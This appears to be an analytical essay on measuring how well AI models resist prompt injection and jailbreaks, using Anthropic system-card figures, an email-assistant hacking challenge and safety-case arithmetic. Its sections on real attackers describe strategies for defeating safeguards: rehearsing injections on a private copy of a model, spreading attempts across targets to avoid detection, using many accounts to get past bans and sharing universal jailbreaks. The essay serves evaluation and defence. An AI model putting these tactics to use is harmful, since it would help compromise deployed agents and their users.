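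The forecast for people is speculative, because no people took part in the experiments. A multiple-choice test is a poor measure of how well someone can manipulate a chatbot. Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's success correlated more strongly with scores on the test's social-science questions than with scores on its science and engineering ones, which suggests that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge. They also acknowledge that people keep learning and reuse tricks from one request to the next, whereas the models in the study started afresh each time. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training.

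Evidence from human attackers does not show the same decline. AISI compared capability with robustness using attacks from an earlier public competition and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, where 1 would mean that capability fully predicted robustness). In the injection arena, the correlation between capability and success rate was also weak and not statistically significant. One reason may be that these comparisons covered only fairly advanced models, which can make a broader trend hard to see, while Panfilov and colleagues' targets ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama to OpenAI's o3. Prompt injection is also a different task from getting a model to answer a forbidden question.

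The prediction about stronger AI attackers has better support. Kurakin and colleagues found that more capable models made better attackers, partly because they were better at wording injections so that they did not look suspicious. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic's two-stage classifier system withstood 569,000 attempts in its bounty without a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

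In that case, the bounty's participants had reached their own limit before the defense's. The experts' success doesn't show how much of the difference came from the tools rather than skill. Testing that would require giving the same people the same hours with and without an AI attacker.

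## Multi-attempt figures in developers' reports and the claims they support

AI companies usually release a model with a system card, a long document that describes how they tested the model and what they found. Some system cards give the success rate of prompt injections at two or three budgets, such as one attempt and 200 attempts. These figures are points on an attack budget curve. Customers use them to decide what an AI agent may do for them, so it matters which claims the figures can support.

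In early 2026, VentureBeat reported that only one AI developer, Anthropic, was publishing multi-attempt figures. Figures for other companies' models sometimes come from other sources. The 34% figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon came from Kurakin and colleagues' paper on agent swarms, and Anthropic has published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 next to its own. Anthropic's November card for Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, still covered prompt injection.

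### Six results from two system cards

The results below come from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). In the computer-use tests, the agent works through a graphical interface. Shade is an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human advice. All the results are for models using extended thinking, meaning they reason at length before acting.

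| Model and test | Attack | Attempts per scenario | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | Shade | 200 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | Stronger version of Shade | 200 | 11 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | Recorded attacks | 15 | 2.0% | – |
| Opus 5, coding | Shade, trained on earlier models | 200 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
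| Opus 5, computer use | Shade, tuned on the test scenarios | 200 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, browser | Attacks by professional red-teamers | 10 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The attacks may have changed between February and July, so the figures are not safe evidence that Opus 5 is worse than Opus 4.6 at resisting attacks on coding agents, or that it is far better at resisting them in computer use. Comparisons within one card are more reliable. In the July card, Opus 5 does better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on all four tests. For example, without safeguards, the browser attacks broke 81 of 129 scenarios on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Opus 5.

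### Attempts and scenarios

The 0% success rate for Opus 4.6 in coding was measured with a budget of 200 attempts for each scenario, although VentureBeat described it as "across 200 attempts". The other models' results at 200 attempts are all multiples of 2.5%, which implies 40 scenarios, the number Anthropic gives in later cards. Shade therefore made about 8,000 attempts in total. The computer-use results are multiples of one fourteenth, so the reported 78.6% without safeguards corresponds to 11 of 14 scenarios, and the 57.1% with safeguards corresponds to 8 of 14.

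The computer-use figure for Opus 4.6 without safeguards was 17.8% at one attempt. That isn't a multiple of one fourteenth, so it must average over several attempts per scenario. Two points don't determine the curve between them. If the 11 broken scenarios were all equally easy, the ASR at ten attempts would be about 73%. If two of them broke every time, one broke about half the time, and eight broke once in 200 attempts, it would be about 24%. Both cases fit the published figures. Someone who expects attackers to get about ten attempts would need a third point near there.

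More recent cards report both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios broken at least once, and the two can move in opposite directions. In a coding test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts on Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41% when safeguards were added, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 of 40. In the extra scenarios, no attempt had succeeded without the safeguards and one in 200 succeeded with them. Anthropic found that the increase was well within what chance would produce. When successes are this rare, a few lucky attempts can noticeably change the number of scenarios broken at least once.

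The share of attempts that succeed can also mislead, because it averages across scenarios. On Opus 5, about 15 of the 2,800 computer-use attempts succeeded, or 0.54%, and all of them were in one scenario. The chance of success per attempt was therefore about 7.5% in that scenario and too small to observe in the other 13. Someone whose agent does similar work to that one scenario faces a risk much higher than 0.54%.

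Larger budgets can also separate models that look the same at one attempt. On Agent Red Teaming, a Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against each of Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. With 100 attempts, the figures were 4.8%, 6.1% and 9.6%. Anthropic has since retired this benchmark because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases. Results on the replacement cover 1, 10 and 15 attempts, so the published curve now ends much earlier.

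### Replayed attacks

The replacement is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with AISI, its US counterpart and several AI developers, using 28 new scenarios. People attacked a range of models in a competition. The testers then chose 1,130 of the attacks that had worked on several models and replayed them against other models. The 2.0% for Opus 5 is the chance that an attacker with 15 tries from this collection succeeds at least once.

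| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if all were equally likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The measured figures at 15 attempts are lower than those in the last column, so the successes must cluster in the easier scenarios, as they did for Opus 4.5.

The gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 could be due to chance. If each of the 1,130 attacks ran once, Opus 5's 0.2% is about two successes and Opus 4.8's 0.5% is about six. If the two models were equally vulnerable, Opus 5 would have two or fewer of those eight successes about 14% of the time. The other tests in the card are much stronger evidence that Opus 5 is more robust than Opus 4.8. The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly two successes against 35, is too large to be due to chance.

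That comparison still covers only these attacks. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. This would tend to favor the others, so it doesn't explain Opus 5's lead. Anthropic also warns that the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't comparable with the rest, because some of the recorded attacks were written against that model during the competition. Nobody wrote any of these attacks against Opus 5, so 2.0% is probably lower than the rate people would achieve if they attacked it directly.

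The coding test has a similar limitation, although the card lists it under adaptive attackers. Shade learned from the test scenarios using earlier models, including Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic then ran the resulting attacks on Opus 5. An attacker that had learned from Opus 5's own responses might have succeeded in more than 13 scenarios. Attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios, but Anthropic expects a model used in Shade's training to look worse and doesn't compare it directly with the others. Anthropic was also still setting up a bounty in which people would attack Opus 5 themselves.

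The best evidence of how much the attacker matters is in the February card. In the computer-use test, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had an ASR of 0% at 200 attempts. Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker because a test that no model can fail can't measure progress. The new attacker's ASR was 78.6% against the same model with the same number of attempts.

Anthropic has made its browser test harder in the same way, adding more complex pages and stronger attacks when its models stopped failing. This is good practice, but readers can't treat changes in the results from card to card as a trend. In February, attacks succeeded in about 2% of 389 browser scenarios on Opus 4.6 without safeguards. In June, they succeeded in 55% of 129 scenarios on the newer Mythos 5. Most of that difference probably comes from the harder test.

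### Which safeguards were running

A figure describes the model itself, rather than a product, only if it was measured without safeguards. Anthropic's agents often run with probes, which inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Some products also have an "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. An attack on such a product has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

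Customers mostly need the figure for the product with its safeguards. Claude Cowork always runs with probes, so the browser results without safeguards describe a setup that none of its customers have. But many companies build their own agents on Claude through Anthropic's API, and they need the figures without safeguards unless they add equivalent protection.

The browser result with auto mode calls for caution for another reason. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in June, attacks got past the safeguards then in use in 25 of the 129 scenarios. In response, Anthropic developed new safeguards and reported that no attack succeeded against them. Auto mode is probably the same system as these new safeguards, since its July results for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 exactly match theirs from June. If so, the developers built it knowing how the earlier safeguards had failed on these scenarios, and the zero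 may partly reflect a defense that fits this test well. A fresh set of attacks, written by people who know how auto mode works, would be a better check.

The defense can include a second model. Anthropic ran the prompt-injection tests of Claude Fable 5.1 with the product's fallback switched on, so Opus 4.8 answers when a classifier blocks a request. The tests therefore measure realistically what users get, but they don't measure Fable 5.1 alone. Since Opus 4.8 is much easier to attack than later models, an attacker might benefit from triggering the fallback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, states in its summary that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. These tests best support claims of this kind, which compare two models under the same attacks.

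### What a zero shows

When n independent trials all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance p of success per trial is about 3/n, as in the forecasts from short tests. The limit is the value of p at which a run of n failures would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −log(0.05), which is 2.996. This upper bound is not an estimate, and p may be much lower or exactly zero.

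The bound depends on what the tester counts as a trial.

| Result | One trial is | n | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, a single coding scenario | An attempt on that scenario | 200 | 1.5% |
| Opus 4.6, the whole coding test | A scenario, attacked 200 times | 40 | About 7% |
| Opus 5, browser with auto mode | A scenario, attacked 10 times | 129 | 2.3% |

A buyer who wants to know how many of their own tasks an attacker could break should count the scenarios in the coding test, not the attempts. Pooling all 8,000 attempts would give a bound of 0.04% per attempt, but 200 attempts on one scenario are not 200 independent pieces of evidence about other scenarios.

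Even on a single scenario, 200 failed attempts are consistent with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 2,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

The Decoder reported the browser result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Zero failures is good news, but it is also consistent with a low failure rate. If attacks of this kind could break one scenario in a hundred, a test of 129 scenarios would find no failures 27% of the time. The result also doesn't show that Opus 5 with auto mode is better than Opus 4.8 with auto mode, which failed in one of the 129 scenarios. Testing several models doesn't lower the upper bound on any one model's failure rate, because the scenarios and attacks are the same.

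The bound also applies to hours of testing. If outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, and testers find them at a constant rate, that rate could still be as high as about one per 330 hours.

### Six thousand failed emails

A public challenge in 2026 also recorded no successful attacks, over a much larger number of attempts (6,000). *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email an AI assistant and make it leak a secret. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6, and its prompt included a short list of rules telling it never to reveal credentials, change its own files, run commands or send data out because of something in an email.

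With n = 6,000, the upper bound is 0.05%, or one success per 2,000 emails. The bound applies to another email from the same crowd, aimed at the same assistant and the same secret. It also assumes that the emails were independent, but they can't have been fully independent because many people try the same well-known tricks. If the 6,000 emails contained only 300 different ideas, the bound on the chance that a new idea works would be 1%.

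Participants made three attempts each on average, so most of them probably didn't spend long on it. In Anthropic's bounties on its classifiers, by comparison, successful participants typically needed around 30 hours.

The bound doesn't cover an attacker with a new method, because such an attacker isn't a random draw from the crowd. Suppose one person in 10,000 knows a method that always works. There is an 82% chance that none of 2,000 participants knows it, so the challenge would probably end with no successes. The 0.05% bound would be correct for ordinary participants, but someone who knew the method would get the secret on the first attempt. No number of failures by other people rules this out. Testers can only make it less likely, by recruiting people with different skills and giving them time and a reason to use their best methods.

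The Opus 4.6 results also show that zero successful attacks on one task is weak evidence of robustness on others. In the computer-use test, 17.8% of attacks succeeded against the model without safeguards. At that rate, 6,000 straight failures against the email assistant would have been practically impossible. The email assistant had a different task, simpler inputs and explicit rules, and its attackers had not trained against Claude.

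Willison draws about the right conclusion. He thinks the labs' training has made these attacks much harder, but he still advises against any system where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

### How many attempts real attackers get

To estimate risk from a curve, a developer needs to know where real attackers fall on its horizontal axis. Anthropic argues that they are usually further left than its automated attackers, which optimize against the test scenarios and get many attempts. Real attackers don't know exactly how their target has set up its agent, and each further attempt raises the chance of detection.

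Bans have a large effect on jailbreaks, because the attacker needs an account. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the provider notices each failed attempt and bans the account with probability d. The attacker continues until one or the other happens. The chance that success comes first is

s = p / (p + (1 − p)·d).

With p = 0.2% and d = 10%, the account lasts about ten attempts on average, and its curve levels off at s = 2.0%. If the provider notices only 1% of failed attempts, the curve levels off at 17%, and without bans a patient attacker would eventually succeed.

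The attacker can respond by opening more accounts. With d = 10%, 35 accounts give an even chance of at least one success. The developer's protection then depends on how hard it is to open 35 accounts, each of which may need a different phone number and payment card. Rate limits delay the attacker without reducing the number of attempts, so they mainly help if the developer uses the time to find and fix the weakness.

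Sharing jailbreaks reduces the number of attempts each attacker needs. If an attacker spends 5,000 attempts finding a universal jailbreak and then publishes it, the next person needs only one. A defense that survives 1,000 attempts by any single user may therefore still fail when thousands of users try to break it, and once one of them shares a universal jailbreak, all of them can use it.

Bans are less useful against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account on the service under attack. In Irarrázaval's challenge, so many emails arrived that Google suspended the target's account.

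An attacker can also practice in private. The details of a company's agent may be secret, but anyone can rent the same model, build a similar agent and attack it hundreds of times. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 injections, of which one works half the time and the others never work. Their average success rate is 0.05%. After testing them all on the practice agent, the attacker uses only the one that works, and that single attempt has a 50% chance of success if the practice agent is similar enough to the target. For this kind of attacker, the success rate at 200 attempts is a better guide than the rate at one, even when the target is attacked only once.

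### Counting expected breaches

Many attackers don't care which target they break. Anthropic points out that a single injection on a public web page can affect every agent that reads it. The number of breaches to expect is then

expected breaches = number of targets × chance that each target breaks.

In the coding results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.56% of attempts succeeded without probes and 0.18% with them. At 200 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios without probes and 4 of 40 with them. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 attempts and can spread them across many targets or concentrate them on a few.

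| Use of 10,000 attempts | Expected breaches without probes | Expected breaches with probes |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt on each of 10,000 targets | 56 | 18 |
| 200 attempts on each of 50 targets | 16 | 5 |

Spreading the attempts across targets breaks more of them, because repeated attempts on the same target often succeed more than once or never. It also makes detection harder, since no single victim sees a burst of attacks. But an attacker who wants one particular company's data has to concentrate the attempts on that company, and has a 10% chance of getting the data even with probes running. At a success rate of 0.18% per attempt, a chosen victim therefore faces a moderate risk, and a broad attack is nearly certain to hurt someone.

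A quick response reduces the total number of breaches. If the developer notices the broad attack and blocks it after 2,000 targets, an attacker who doesn't use probes gets about 11 breaches instead of 56. The total depends as much on how quickly the developer responds as on the attack's success rate, and no system card reports a curve for response speed.

The calculation assumes that the real targets resemble the 40 scenarios and that the real attacker is about as good as Shade. It also gives only an average. If an injection's success depends mostly on its wording, most broad attacks will compromise no agents and a few will compromise thousands. The average can be the same when successes are spread evenly across attacks, but an insurer or a security team would plan for the two cases very differently.

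### From red-team effort to a safety case

For jailbreaks, the number of attackers and their persistence matter more than the number of exposed agents. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to account for attackers' number and persistence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases are common in industries such as nuclear power. The paper's example is about a hypothetical developer of an AI assistant.

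The developer first pays a red team to get around the safeguards and estimates how much effort this takes. It then enters the estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much more harm people would do with the assistant than without it. Safeguards lower this figure by making some people give up. The developer keeps updating the estimate after release so that it can respond before the risk becomes too high.

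Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose 500 people a year try to carry out a serious cyberattack, and an assistant without safeguards would raise each person's chance of success by one percentage point. That adds five successful attacks a year. If breaking the safeguards takes 30 hours, and only 4% of these people have the patience and skill to do it, the assistant adds 0.2 successful attacks a year. If someone publishes a jailbreak that takes an hour to use, and 60% of people are willing to use it, the rate rises to three a year until the developer blocks the jailbreak. If the developer blocks it after two weeks, the assistant adds about 0.3 successful attacks that year. If blocking it takes six months, the assistant adds 1.6.

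This approach is useful because it connects a red team's hours to something people care about. It also makes clear which other conditions have to hold. For example, a developer could double the effort needed for a jailbreak and still be worse off than a competitor that fixes published jailbreaks faster.

Nobody knows how many people would attempt such an attack or how quickly they would give up, and the result is proportional to both guesses. The argument also assumes that the red team is at least as good as the real attackers. If real attackers have better tools, the 30 hours could be three. The argument is therefore much more convincing when its conclusion would hold even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten.

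### Is a costly attack the same as a secure system?

Nasr and colleagues hold that a defense is not secure if an attacker can beat it with a day of ordinary GPU time. Ehghaghi and colleagues hold that the realistic goal is to increase the resources an attacker needs. These positions are closer than they sound, because even good encryption only increases those resources, though by so much that nobody could ever supply them. They differ on whether smaller increases count as security.

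The case for counting attempts is that most attackers will spend only so much. If a fraud brings in $20 per victim and each victim costs $60 to attack, few people will bother. Developers can also use the cost of an attack to measure progress, whereas classifying models as "secure" or "not secure" would put every current model in the same category.

A high attack cost may not deter attackers who pay it only once, as with a reusable jailbreak template. At $2.50 an hour for a GPU, a day of searching costs $60, which is too much to spend on one victim worth $20 but less than a cent per victim across 10,000. Attackers' costs also fall as hardware and attack software improve, so a defense that is expensive to break may be cheap to break a year later.

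The right standard therefore depends on the claim. Cost is the right measure for claims that a defense reduces total fraud, spam or casual misuse, because these attackers stop when attacking no longer pays. It is also enough for comparing two models under the same attack. Nasr and colleagues' standard suits claims that a system can be trusted with something irreplaceable. A company that lets an agent read strangers' emails and move its money needs to know that a determined person with a day to spare will fail. The same standard applies to help with mass-casualty weapons, because the attacker may not care about money and even one success is unacceptable.

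Opus 5's coding results with probes do well by the standard of attacker effort, since an attacker needs nearly twelve times as many attempts per success as against Opus 4.8 with the same protection. They do badly by the other standard, since Shade still broke 4 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts each, and anyone with a day to spare could make that many.
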